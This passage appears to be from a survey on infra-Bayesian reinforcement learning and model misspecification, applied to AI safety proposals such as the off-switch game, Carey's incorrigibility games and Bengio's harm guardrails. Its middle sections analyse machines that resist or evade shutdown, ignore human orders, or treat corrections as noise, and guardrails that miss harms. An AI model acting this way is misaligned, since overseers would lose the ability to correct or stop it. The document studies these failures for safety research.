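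A commenter on the essay replied that a regret bound is only a minimum standard, and that natural algorithms would behave better than the bound requires. For example, an algorithm that follows the best policy for some currently plausible hypothesis would touch the stove only if a plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. The commenter proposed a stricter standard, that the agent's policy should approach one that remains optimal when the world contains a little random noise. The commenter then withdrew it in that form because two hypotheses can both be true without any single policy being optimal for both.

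With a contrived prior, the false promises in Morse code that could mislead a Bayesian agent can also mislead an agent following an infra-Bayes-optimal policy. Matolcsi concludes that the general guarantees proved so far are "pretty weak", but he considers it plausible that the theory brings researchers closer to an answer.

### Regret bounds

Kosoy's thesis and the paper with Appel prove bounds for settings with too many actions to try them all. In one of the thesis's examples, a city sets the durations of its traffic lights every day. One road leads to the beach, another leads to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Each hypothesis fixes the expected number of trips on the third road and the expected combined number of trips to the beach and the cinema, but not how people divide their trips between the two, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. Drivers may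 also react abruptly when a light's duration crosses some threshold. The usual theories of multi-armed bandits require either stable probabilities or rewards that vary regularly with the action, and this problem has neither.

The thesis assumes that linear equations define each credal set, as in the traffic example, and that a vector of D unknown parameters determines the equations. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. It picks the one with the highest maximin value and repeats that hypothesis's best action until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set. If the agent earns at least as much as the chosen hypothesis guarantees, it has no regret in that period. If it earns less, the outcomes contradict the hypothesis and the agent can eventually reject it.

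Over N rounds, the regret of this method is at most of the order of

(R/S) × D² × W^(5/6) × √N,

leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with N. Here W is the number of independent equations that define each set, R measures the scale of the parameters, and S is small when a set meets the boundary of the possible distributions at a shallow angle. The number of actions does not appear. Regret per round falls in proportion to 1/√N, as it does for Hedge. For some classes, in which confusing two hypotheses is never a close call, Kosoy proves that total regret grows only like a power of the logarithm of N.

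Kosoy acknowledges that the bound compares the agent only with what it could guarantee against the worst drivers the hypothesis allows. If drivers are more predictable than that, some other setting of the lights may do much better, and the bound does not guarantee that the agent will find it.

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to any class of such hypotheses. Their algorithm combines a forecaster with a rule for choosing actions. The forecaster is a prediction market like the earlier one for incomplete models, with one bettor for each hypothesis, but it comes with an explicit bound on its errors. For 1,000 hypotheses, the total squared distance between the forecasts and the true set is at most 10.6 with 95% probability, however many rounds there are. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, as it does for a Bayes mixture. (The distance is the *Hellinger distance*, another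 measure of how much two distributions differ.)

A forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still overestimate rewards. Suppose the hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7 on average, and the arm pays 0.8 while the market forecasts 0.9. The hypothesis allows that forecast, so no bettor bets against it, and the agent keeps expecting more than it receives. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. With 95% probability, this keeps the total overestimate over 10,000 rounds below about 411, or 0.041 a round.

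The other half of the algorithm chooses actions that either yield high reward or provide information. Appel and Kosoy measure how difficult this is with a version of the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which is roughly the regret the agent must risk against hypotheses that its actions cannot yet distinguish from its current forecast. If the coefficient shrinks quickly enough as the forecast improves, and a good enough forecaster exists, the algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T. If the coefficient shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve regret below T^α, for some fixed α between 0 and 1.

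They apply the theory to two cases. For the linear problems in the thesis, the bound becomes proportional to D instead of D². The second case is reinforcement learning in episodes of H steps, where S is now the number of states, A is the number of actions, and an opponent may influence each change of state within limits the learner doesn't know. If rewards are suitably bounded, the regret over T episodes is at most of order H√(S³AT), again leaving out logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3) instead of √T. The new bound depends more heavily on the number of states, so it may be better only after very many episodes. Ignoring constants, logarithms and a factor of H due to different assumptions about rewards, it becomes better when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for 10 states and two actions.

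The weaker definition of regret is necessary in this second case. Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that, for some of these problems, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. They also explain that the hypotheses don't have to be close to the truth everywhere, although the usual bounds for misspecified models typically require this. A hypothesis can describe one region of the world precisely and leave another completely unspecified.

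Neither set of results covers traps, because each episode starts afresh under the same hypothesis, so a mistake cannot permanently lower what the hypothesis guarantees. Appel and Kosoy also say that their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve regret proportional to √T in the second case. This is a significant gap, because the main argument against realizability is that agents lack the computing power to run a true hypothesis.

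### Updating and a first implementation

An infra-Bayesian agent needs more than a set of distributions to update consistently. Suppose its set contains two distributions and their mixtures, and that it rains with probability 0.5 under both. If it rains, the agent can take a certain reward of 0.5 or a gamble that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 under the first distribution and 0.8 under the second. If it stays dry, the agent receives 1 under the first distribution and 0 under the second. Before the agent sees the weather, the worst-case expected reward is 0.4 for planning to gamble and 0.25 for planning to take the certain reward, so it plans to gamble. But if it sees rain and conditions each distribution on it, the gamble's worst case falls to 0.2, and the agent abandons its plan. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by attaching two numbers to each distribution: a *scale*, which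 is the probability the distribution gave to what the agent has seen, and an *offset*, which is the expected reward contributed by possibilities that did not happen. Both distributions have a scale of 0.5, and their offsets are 0.5 and 0. The gamble is now worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6 under the first and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 under the second. Its worst case is 0.4 again, compared with 0.25 for the certain reward, so the agent keeps to its plan.

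Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues implemented this update rule in what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The program stores only the corner points of each set, since the worst case always occurs at one of them. When each set has a single member, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian with the same hypotheses, which provides a check that the program works.

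In one experiment, an unknown process changes the payout probabilities of two arms every round, keeping the first between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and would keep doing so even if the first arm paid more for a long time. Bayesian agents that are certain of one particular pair of probabilities may choose either arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted range would also choose the second arm.

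Another experiment uses *Newcomb's problem*, in which a predictor fills an opaque box with 10 if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. The agent can also take a transparent box that contains 1. When the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, the infra-Bayesian agent makes the better choice and takes only the opaque box. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this experiment tests its decision rule but not its learning.

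The main learning experiment has two arms, which pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, each pull of the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary prior probabilities for which arm pays more often, but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky. The table shows the results for Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest expected reward, with regret measured against an agent that knows which world it is in.

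| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and exactly as well as one with the right prior. Thompson sampling hardly helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose catastrophe rate was 0.645. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had about 100 times the median regret of a Bayesian with the right prior.

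The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Under those settings, each pull of that arm adds 9.6 to regret on average, and each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4. A median regret of 39.6 therefore means that the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100 in a typical safe world. It treats the better arm as a possible trap and never revises that view, because pulling the other arm provides no evidence about whether the trap exists. This is not a failure by the infra-Bayesian definition, because the agent earns what it could guarantee if the world might be risky.

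The misinformed Bayesian's results suggest that it usually pulled the trapped arm until the first catastrophe and then stopped. Its chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 such pulls would be 63%, close to the reported rate. The true world was among its hypotheses, but with too little weight to act on before the damage occurred, so the experiment tests a bad prior rather than non-realizability. With the same numbers, a Bayesian that knows which arm gives rewards more often avoids that arm if it thinks the probability that the world is risky is above 4%. A Bayesian that considered the two kinds of world equally likely would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent.

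A test this small can show that the update rule and the maximin rule run on a computer and behave as the theory predicts, including that caution leads to worse results in safe worlds. It doesn't establish how the approach would perform with many hypotheses, changing states or a world outside the Bayesian's class. Aryal and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

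## AI safety proposals that assume the truth is in the prior

Some proposals for safe AI rely on a Bayesian agent that learns what people want, or which actions would harm them, and acts cautiously while it is unsure. The proofs that such an agent is safe assume that the truth is among its hypotheses. If it isn't, the agent can become confident in a wrong answer and stop being cautious too early.

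### The off-switch game

In an *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and a machine both try to maximize the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the machine has to infer it from the human's behaviour. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game of this kind to study when a machine would let a person turn it off. The machine can immediately take an action worth U to the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off.

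Suppose the machine thinks that U is equally likely to be +2 or −1. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. A rational human who knows U allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the machine gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

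Their analysis also covers people who make mistakes. A *noisily rational* human allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. The machine's incentive to wait grows with its own uncertainty and shrinks as the human becomes less reliable. This is sometimes desirable, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a machine that is certain of U has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, that with an imperfectly rational human, uncertainty is a necessary condition for the machine to leave its off switch working. It is not a sufficient condition, because the machine can be uncertain between values that are all wrong.

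### When every hypothesis favours the action

Suppose the machine assigns equal probability to the action being worth +1 or +2, but it is really worth −1. The human is noisily rational with β = 1, and the machine knows this. The machine expects the human to say "off" 27% of the time if the action is worth +1 and 12% of the time if it is worth +2, but she actually says it 73% of the time. The table shows what the machine believes after it hears "off" several times in a row, assuming the human makes each decision independently.

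| "Off" commands heard | Weight on +1 | Weight on +2 | Value of acting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The machine learns from the commands by lowering its estimate of the action's value, but never below +1, so it treats every command as a mistake. Waiting always looks worse than acting, because in the machine's model the action is always good and the human can only prevent it. If the machine instead believed that the human was perfectly rational, it would be indifferent between acting and waiting. An "off" command would then have probability zero under both hypotheses, and the posterior given by Bayes' rule would be undefined.

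*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review, notes that the prior's influence decreases as data accumulate, so a wrong prior is less troublesome than a wrong model. Here the prior weights on +1 and +2 soon stop mattering, but no amount of data can make up for the missing −1.

### Carey's faulty machines

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecification to future work. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed its effects in a series of small games. In the first, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows the value of θ, while the machine gives each value a probability of one half. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error and the machine calculates 2 + 52θ instead.

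A faulty machine believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. In 5% of cases the machine is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected reward. No other case is worth more than 2, so the expected reward is negative whatever the human does. Adding a state in which the human can order a shutdown changes nothing, because the faulty machine ignores that order too.

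Carey then hard-codes the machine to obey the shutdown order. The human can now always ask for the safe action and shut the machine down if it does something else. This strategy earns a reward of 1 if the machine works and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the machine can reach the risky outcome by a route that avoids the off switch, a faulty machine takes that route, and the expected reward is negative again.

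Rewarding the machine for shutting down does not reliably solve this. If the reward is large, a working machine also shuts itself down and does nothing useful. Carey's other attempt is to give the machine the reward it would have expected from continuing. The machine then keeps its off switch if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the switch if doing so would bring even a tiny gain, for instance because it can use the switch's parts for something else.

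The games show that the earlier theorems give no protection against the kind of error people want an off switch for. They do not show how often real systems would fail this way, because Carey invented the payoffs and the 10% error rate. He recommends a shutdown module that is small and simple enough to verify, that works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong, and that the machine has no incentive to remove. He thinks such a system is feasible within assistance games but does not construct one.

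### Missing features and wrong models of people

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a less extreme error. In their repeated game, a human orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot decides whether to obey. Each action's value is a weighted sum of its features. Only the human knows the weights, so the robot estimates them from her orders. Inferring a person's goals from their behavior in this way is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

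A robot with a correct model does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the human makes mistakes. The proof that it eventually performs optimally assumes that the prior gives weight to the human's true preferences. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots that considered too many or too few features. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than robots with the right model, and eventually did just as well. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed.

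A robot that is missing features can receive orders that its known features cannot explain. Suppose three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both features the robot knows, and the human orders the middle one for some other reason. No weights on those two features make the middle action the single best choice, so the robot never has a positive reason to obey.

The robot may also be wrong about how error-prone the human is. Milli and colleagues prove that this error does not change the choices of a robot that acts on the single most likely set of weights, because it rescales all the robot's estimates by the same factor. It does affect a robot that follows the full Bayesian posterior. In the off-switch example, suppose the machine also considers the true value, −1, with a prior weight of 0.001. After six "off" commands in a row, the weight on −1 rises to 0.44 and the machine prefers to wait for the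 human's decision. If the machine believes that β is 10 instead of 1, it needs 62 commands.

Even when the hypothesis class contains the truth, a person's behaviour may not reveal their goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a case in which every action that is optimal for one goal is also optimal for another. Suppose the true goal has one optimal action, the other goal has two, and the human picks at random among optimal actions. Seeing the shared action then raises the true goal's probability only from 1/2 to 2/3. If both goals have the same optimal actions, the observation doesn't change the probabilities at all.

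An agent that modifies itself could introduce misspecification that its designers had avoided. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes an agent that simplifies its own hypothesis space to do better on a narrow measure, and can then no longer represent concepts such as consent or harm. As a result, it treats human corrections about those concepts as noise. The paper does not claim that this has happened in any deployed system.

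Other researchers assume that the model is nearly right instead of exactly right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a bound on the probability of unsafe behaviour if the machine's estimate of its objective is within ε of the true value on every history. This allows for small errors on every history but not for a large error on any one. In Carey's game, the faulty machine values the risky action at 54 when it is worth −50, so ε would have to be at least 104.

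### Guardrails that consult several theories

A different family of proposals places a check between an AI system and the world. Yoshua Bengio's talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* explains the idea with a robot facing two doors. Two theories fit everything the robot has seen. Under the first, going left kills people and going right gets the robot cake. Under the second, going left gets it cake and going right does nothing. A robot that picks one theory at random and acts on it has a 25% chance of killing people, while a robot that considers both theories goes right.

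Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turn this into a rule with a guarantee. The guardrail lists the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. It blocks an action if any kept theory gives a probability of harm above a threshold.

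| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Kept if α = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.01 | yes |
| Second | 0.08 | 0.30 | yes |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.90 | no |

The guardrail's estimate for this action is 0.30, while the average over all three theories is 0.05. The third theory would have raised the estimate to 0.90, but the guardrail excludes it because it is too improbable.

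The guarantee requires the guardrail to keep the true theory. Bengio and colleagues show that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight never increases on average, whatever the order or dependence of the data. The probability that the posterior weight ever falls below δ times the prior weight is therefore at most δ. If α is less than δ times the prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail always keeps the true theory and never underestimates the probability of harm. If the prior weight is zero, no positive α satisfies this condition, and the ln(1/w) bound on prediction errors also fails.

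Their experiment uses ten-armed slot machines that explode if a reward is too high. The rewards depend on one of 1,024 possible vectors, and the agent starts with equal weight on each, so the truth is always in the class. For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, α has to be below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also most rewards. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories. The experiment tests how cautious the rule is when its assumption holds, but it doesn't test what happens when the assumption fails.

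### When the true theory of harm is missing

Suppose that in Bengio's example the door on the right is actually the one that kills people. Under both theories that door is safe, so the guardrail's estimate of harm is zero at every value of α. Taking the worst case over a set of theories does not help if they all have the same error.

Bengio and colleagues make two suggestions. The first applies to independent draws from a fixed distribution, and replaces the true theory with the theories that have the smallest relative entropy from the truth, since the posterior concentrates on them, as in Berk's theorem. But a theory with the smallest relative entropy can still underestimate harm. Suppose an action causes harm 1% of the time, and an unrelated everyday event happens half the time. One theory gives the everyday event its correct probability but gives harm a probability of only 0.1%. Another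 gives harm its correct probability but gives the everyday event a probability of 60%. The first theory's relative entropy from the truth is 0.014 nats per observation and the second's is 0.020, so the posterior concentrates on the first. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5% then allows the action, although its true risk is twice the threshold.

Bengio and colleagues' second suggestion is to look for bounds that need only partial explanations of the data, much as people tell cautious stories about what could go wrong. They say this might remove the need for a prior that gives weight to a single correct model of everything. The idea resembles Kosoy's use of incomplete models, but they list it as an open problem.

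Later work in this programme moves the assumption elsewhere. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, and cites assistance games as a precedent for acting conservatively under uncertainty. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) analyse the predictor in this design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They train it to match the posterior and place it behind a guardrail. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. Here R is the largest share, before training, of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that R is small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards the predictor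 for the effects of its predictions.

In this theorem, harm means harm as predicted by the posterior. In the altered two-door example, a predictor that matched the posterior exactly would approve the door on the right and still count as safe under the theorem. More computation brings the predictor closer to the posterior, which may itself be wrong, and the paper states that whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems". The 2024 guarantee concerned actual harm but assumed a true theory. The 2026 guarantee drops that assumption but does not establish whether the posterior is right.

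### Larger classes, catch-alls and checks

The simplest reply is to include more hypotheses. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, missing features did lasting damage but extra ones did not, and in the off-switch example a weight of just 0.001 on the true value is enough for six commands to change the machine's behaviour. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a machine that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies is easier to switch off but less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Carey adds that reasoning about all possible worlds and all possible values is intractable. A designer therefore has to leave some hypotheses out without knowing in advance whether they will matter.

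A designer could also add a *catch-all*, a hypothesis that stands for everything nobody thought of. To gain or lose weight, it must assign probabilities to observations. Suppose the off-switch machine, which considers only +1 and +2, gets a catch-all that predicts "off" half the time and has a prior weight of 0.01. The human says "off" 73% of the time, so the catch-all fits better than either hypothesis and typically outweighs them after about 11 of her decisions. But it doesn't assign a value to the action, so the designer has to add a rule, such as "defer to the human if the catch-all has most of the weight".

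This works only when the false hypotheses predict badly. In the altered two-door example, both theories fit all the past data. Suppose we add a catch-all hypothesis that every action is harmful. It starts with a weight of 0.01 and gives each past observation half the probability that the two theories do. With α = 0.00005, the guardrail blocks every action at first, but it drops the catch-all after eight observations and then allows the fatal door. If the catch-all never lost weight, the guardrail would block every action forever.

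The third reply is to test the model. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) describes a workflow in which statisticians build a model, check it against data and expand it if it fails. The off-switch machine would clearly fail such a check. Its model predicts an average of at most about 27 "off" commands in 100 decisions, and the chance of 73 or more under its best hypothesis is below one in 10^19.

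Milli and colleagues built a check of this kind into their robot. It obeys the first ten orders and counts how many it would have obeyed if it had estimated the weights from that order alone. A robot with a good model should nearly always have obeyed, so if the share is too low, the robot concludes that it is missing features and keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than an unchecked one when features were missing and equally well when none were. The method relies on a property of robots that use the single most likely set of weights, and Milli and colleagues don't know of a similarly simple test for a fully Bayesian robot.

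Checks like this detect only errors that produce bad predictions, and Carey describes a harmful error that produces none. Suppose the human always chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats the two as the same action, and the robot always performs the worse one. The robot predicts every order correctly and passes the check, but it never performs the better action, even if that action is shutting down.

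### Modelling the human

The off-switch theorem models a person with a formula that has one number for how prone they are to error. Before she developed infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy argued that the difficulty of modelling people goes beyond the choice of formula. Inverse reinforcement learning requires a machine to reason about a human whom it presumably cannot simulate exactly. An assistance game also requires the human to reason about the machine, and neither can simulate the other. Kosoy concluded that without solving the grain-of-truth problem, it seems impossible to prove reasonable guarantees for either approach under fairly realistic assumptions.

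The results on misspecification support part of this claim. The proofs for assistance games require the true preferences to have positive weight, and Carey's examples show that the conclusion can fail when they don't. But Milli and colleagues' robot behaved the same even with a wrong estimate of the human's error rate, so at least one guarantee survives an imperfect model of the person. That guarantee still assumes that the human is noisily rational, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people are not. Kosoy's claim is an informal judgement about what anyone could prove, not a theorem, and it doesn't settle whether a designer should prioritise this problem. Her own proposal was to give the machine incomplete models of people's behaviour.

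## Is non-realizability the central obstacle for a theory of alignment?

Kosoy's claim about assistance games is part of a larger argument that no theory of AI alignment can succeed without addressing non-realizability. The argument depends on a view about what kind of evidence alignment requires and a view about what realistic agents can know, and critics dispute both.

### Kosoy's argument

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) describes a research programme that seeks a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Such a theory would let researchers prove that an AI design is aligned within some model, or at least form well-supported conjectures, as cryptographers do. They would then need confidence only in the model's assumptions, rather than in a chain of informal steps that may hide errors. Someone would still have to check the assumptions, since a provably secure login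 system cannot protect a user whose password is their birthday. Kosoy also argues that experiments alone cannot justify predictions about new domains, scales and algorithms. Even an unfinished theory would supply useful concepts, much as "heat" and "entropy" help engine designers without any calculation.

The programme concentrates on agents because Kosoy is concerned about dangers from systems that model the world and make plans. Reinforcement learning is the branch of learning theory that studies such systems. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), she described infra-Bayesianism as a theory devised to solve non-realizability in reinforcement learning, a problem that few researchers had studied in that setting.

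Adam Shimi, who wrote a reader's guide to infra-Bayesianism, lists what someone must accept for the research to make sense:

- Experiments are not enough to ensure that an AI system is aligned.
- The missing guarantees must come from a mathematical theory.
- The best candidate is a theory of reinforcement learning.

Shimi thought almost all alignment researchers agreed about experiments. The need for a mathematical theory was a major source of disagreement, because some doubted that useful theorems existed. Shimi expected less resistance to the focus on reinforcement learning, since many of the doubters worked on deep reinforcement learning.

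Non-realizability becomes relevant once we add the premise that a realistic agent's hypothesis class never contains its environment. Kosoy supports this premise with the argument from irreflexivity. In her 2021 AXRP interview, she gave three reasons for caring about non-realizability. First, she wanted to understand what reinforcement learning means for a system that cannot model its world. Second, a provable form of alignment would have to cover such systems. Third, she saw the same obstacle in embedded agency, self-improving agents, and puzzles in decision theory.

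### The other problems on the agenda

Kosoy warns that people often confuse her programme with infra-Bayesianism, which is only one part of it. She starts from AIXI and lists five problems with it as a model of intelligent agents. The second is the lack of guarantees for particular environments, and non-realizability is one of three difficulties within it. The table shows all five problems, with the second split into those three difficulties.

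| Problem in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* | What goes wrong | Link to non-realizability |
|---|---|---|
| Computational limits | AIXI is uncomputable, and known priors that allow efficient learning cannot describe the real world | A cause of it, because agents can use only hypotheses they can afford to compute |
| Guarantees: traps | No agent can have low regret in every world if some mistakes are permanent | Arises even with the truth in the class |
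| Guarantees: password games | A world with a short description can require exponentially many attempts | Arises even with the truth in the class |
| Guarantees: non-realizability | The true environment is missing from the class | |
| Goals about unobserved things | An agent may care about something it never observes, such as how many people have malaria | Mostly separate |
| The agent's privileged viewpoint | AIXI favours simple descriptions of its own inputs, while scientists favour simple laws of nature | Overlaps through embedded agency |
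| Describing real agents | To learn people's values, a machine must recognize agents and infer what they want | Mostly separate |

Kosoy regards traps and password games as flaws in the usual definition of a guarantee, whereas non-realizability might be a flaw in the agent's design. She argues that even if theorists assumed away traps and accepted exponentially large regret, they would still need to understand non-realizable reinforcement learning. Her programme therefore needs a solution to non-realizability, but the other problems would remain.

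Kosoy's own proposal for alignment, Physicalist Superimitation, depends heavily on solutions to those other problems. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI identifies the agents in it, picks out its user, and infers the user's goals. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected value by those goals. In a later update to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she wrote that the biggest problem with the underlying framework had been *monotonicity*, and reported a proposed solution. Monotonicity means that the framework cannot represent a wish that some computation not happen, so the AI might ignore a user's objection to one. The framework is built on infra-Bayesianism, so its most serious problem had remained even with an answer to non-realizability.

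Kosoy argues that every fundamental question about agency matters for alignment. If an AI lacks some aspect of agency that we do not understand, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs. If it has that aspect, it is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target and designers are likely to miss it when they do not understand part of the system. This argument applies equally to every problem in the table, so it cannot show that non-realizability deserves priority. It also assumes that designers cannot reliably align a system they only partly understand, which many of her critics would dispute.

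### Can theorems establish safety?

In an online exchange with Kosoy, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that theorems could give realistic guarantees of safety. He accepts that theory is useful in engineering, but he thinks that a safety proof about a complicated environment usually needs assumptions that turn out to be false. He gave the example of a designer who proves that a bridge will stand, assuming that no force on it will exceed a certain strength. The bridge then collapses because of resonance, in which small pushes with the right timing build up. Shah said that he would change his mind substantially if someone wrote a mathematical definition of safety that did not merely move the difficulty elsewhere, or a program that could examine an AI system and reliably determine whether it was safe.

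Shah's designer is like a Bayesian with a missing hypothesis, because the model did not include the possibility of collapse. Kosoy replies, much as she does for agents, that the designer does not need to think of resonance beforehand, because it follows from the equations of motion. A proof that the bridge is stable under all forces within certain limits of strength and frequency covers resonance even if nobody has heard of it. Like an incomplete model, the proof's assumption limits the forces and leaves everything else open. The limits still have to be right, so Kosoy suggests that engineers calculate how much a violated assumption would change the result, then use outside knowledge to check that the actual violations are small enough.

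They also disagreed about whether mathematics can express the assumptions that matter. Shah thought that informal assumptions, such as "a human thinking for a day is safe", were more likely to be true than anything one could write down about a neural network. Kosoy answered with a sketch of a proof. Suppose a theorem shows that a certain network can learn any function in a class F, and F contains the function that gives a person's decision after a day's thought. If that function is safe in some formal sense, a network that learns to imitate the person is safe too. Shah expected to find at least one assumption in such a proof implausible. The assumption that F contains the person's function is a form of realizability. Her sketch therefore shows how an informal assumption could enter a proof, but it doesn't solve the problem that the true function may be missing from the class.

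Other researchers share Kosoy's demand for something stronger than tests. Nate Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that some parts of an AI system's design will have to rely on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt. Bengio also looks for guarantees, based on Bayesian posteriors, in *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes calls Kosoy's method "desiderata-first", meaning that she looks for properties that would make an AI safe, then for algorithms that provably have them. Others begin with a likely algorithm and ask how it could fail, but Byrnes argues that the two approaches are less different than they seem.

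Kosoy thinks realistic safety theorems plausibly exist, though she does not claim to know this, and she argues that finding out requires building the theory. Meanwhile, researchers can prepare fallbacks that combine less realistic models with experiments and informal reasoning. Her argument is a good reason for some people to work on the theory, but it does not show that alignment depends on the theory's success.

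### When an approximately right class is enough

Even if no usable class contains the truth, one might come close. Kosoy includes this approach in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. The aim is to prove that regret over T rounds is at most

o(T) + T × (the distance from the true environment to the nearest hypothesis),

where o(T) is a term that grows more slowly than T. She credits Andrea Zanette and colleagues with a result of this form, in which the hypotheses describe the values of actions instead of whole environments. As far as she can tell, a Bayes-optimal agent does not automatically have such a guarantee.

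The right measure of distance depends on the task. Suppose an agent believes that a coin is fair, but the coin lands heads 51% of the time. If the agent earns 1 for each correct call, this mistake lowers its average earnings by at most 0.02 per flip, however long it plays. Now suppose it bets once on whether 10,000 flips will contain more than 5,050 heads. It thinks the probability is about 16%, but it is actually about 84%. The error on each flip is the same as before, but the bet depends on all 10,000 flips together.

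Errors can accumulate for an agent in a similar way. Suppose that for every situation and action, the model's prediction of the next observation is within a total variation distance ε of the truth. Then the world departs from the model with probability at most ε on each step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, the model's estimate of any policy's value is within 0.01 of the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.01, it can be wrong by about 0.5, because the first departure may eliminate all later reward. If the agent can always recover, the loss is much smaller. For example, if each departure eliminates five steps of reward, the average loss at ε = 0.01 is about 0.05.

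An approximately right model is therefore enough when its errors have brief effects and it is accurate for every action the agent might consider. The second condition is hard to check because an agent's data come mostly from the actions it usually takes, as happened with the slot machine agent that kept pulling the worse arm.

A reader of Kosoy's agenda commented that people avoid most traps anyway by noticing that something might be dangerous and then finding an easy, safe test, such as poking an unfamiliar object with a stick. Their model must be good enough to raise the suspicion, but it can be far from complete. This method fails for dangers that no available hypothesis suggests, as in the two-door example, where both theories were wrong about the same door.

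Kosoy does not regard approximation as a rival to infra-Bayesianism. For any ordinary hypothesis μ, she defines an infra-Bayesian one in which an adversary can replace μ with another environment μ′, but must compensate the agent by the distance between them. If f is the agent's reward, its value becomes

min over μ′ of [ E_μ′(f) + d(μ, μ′) ].

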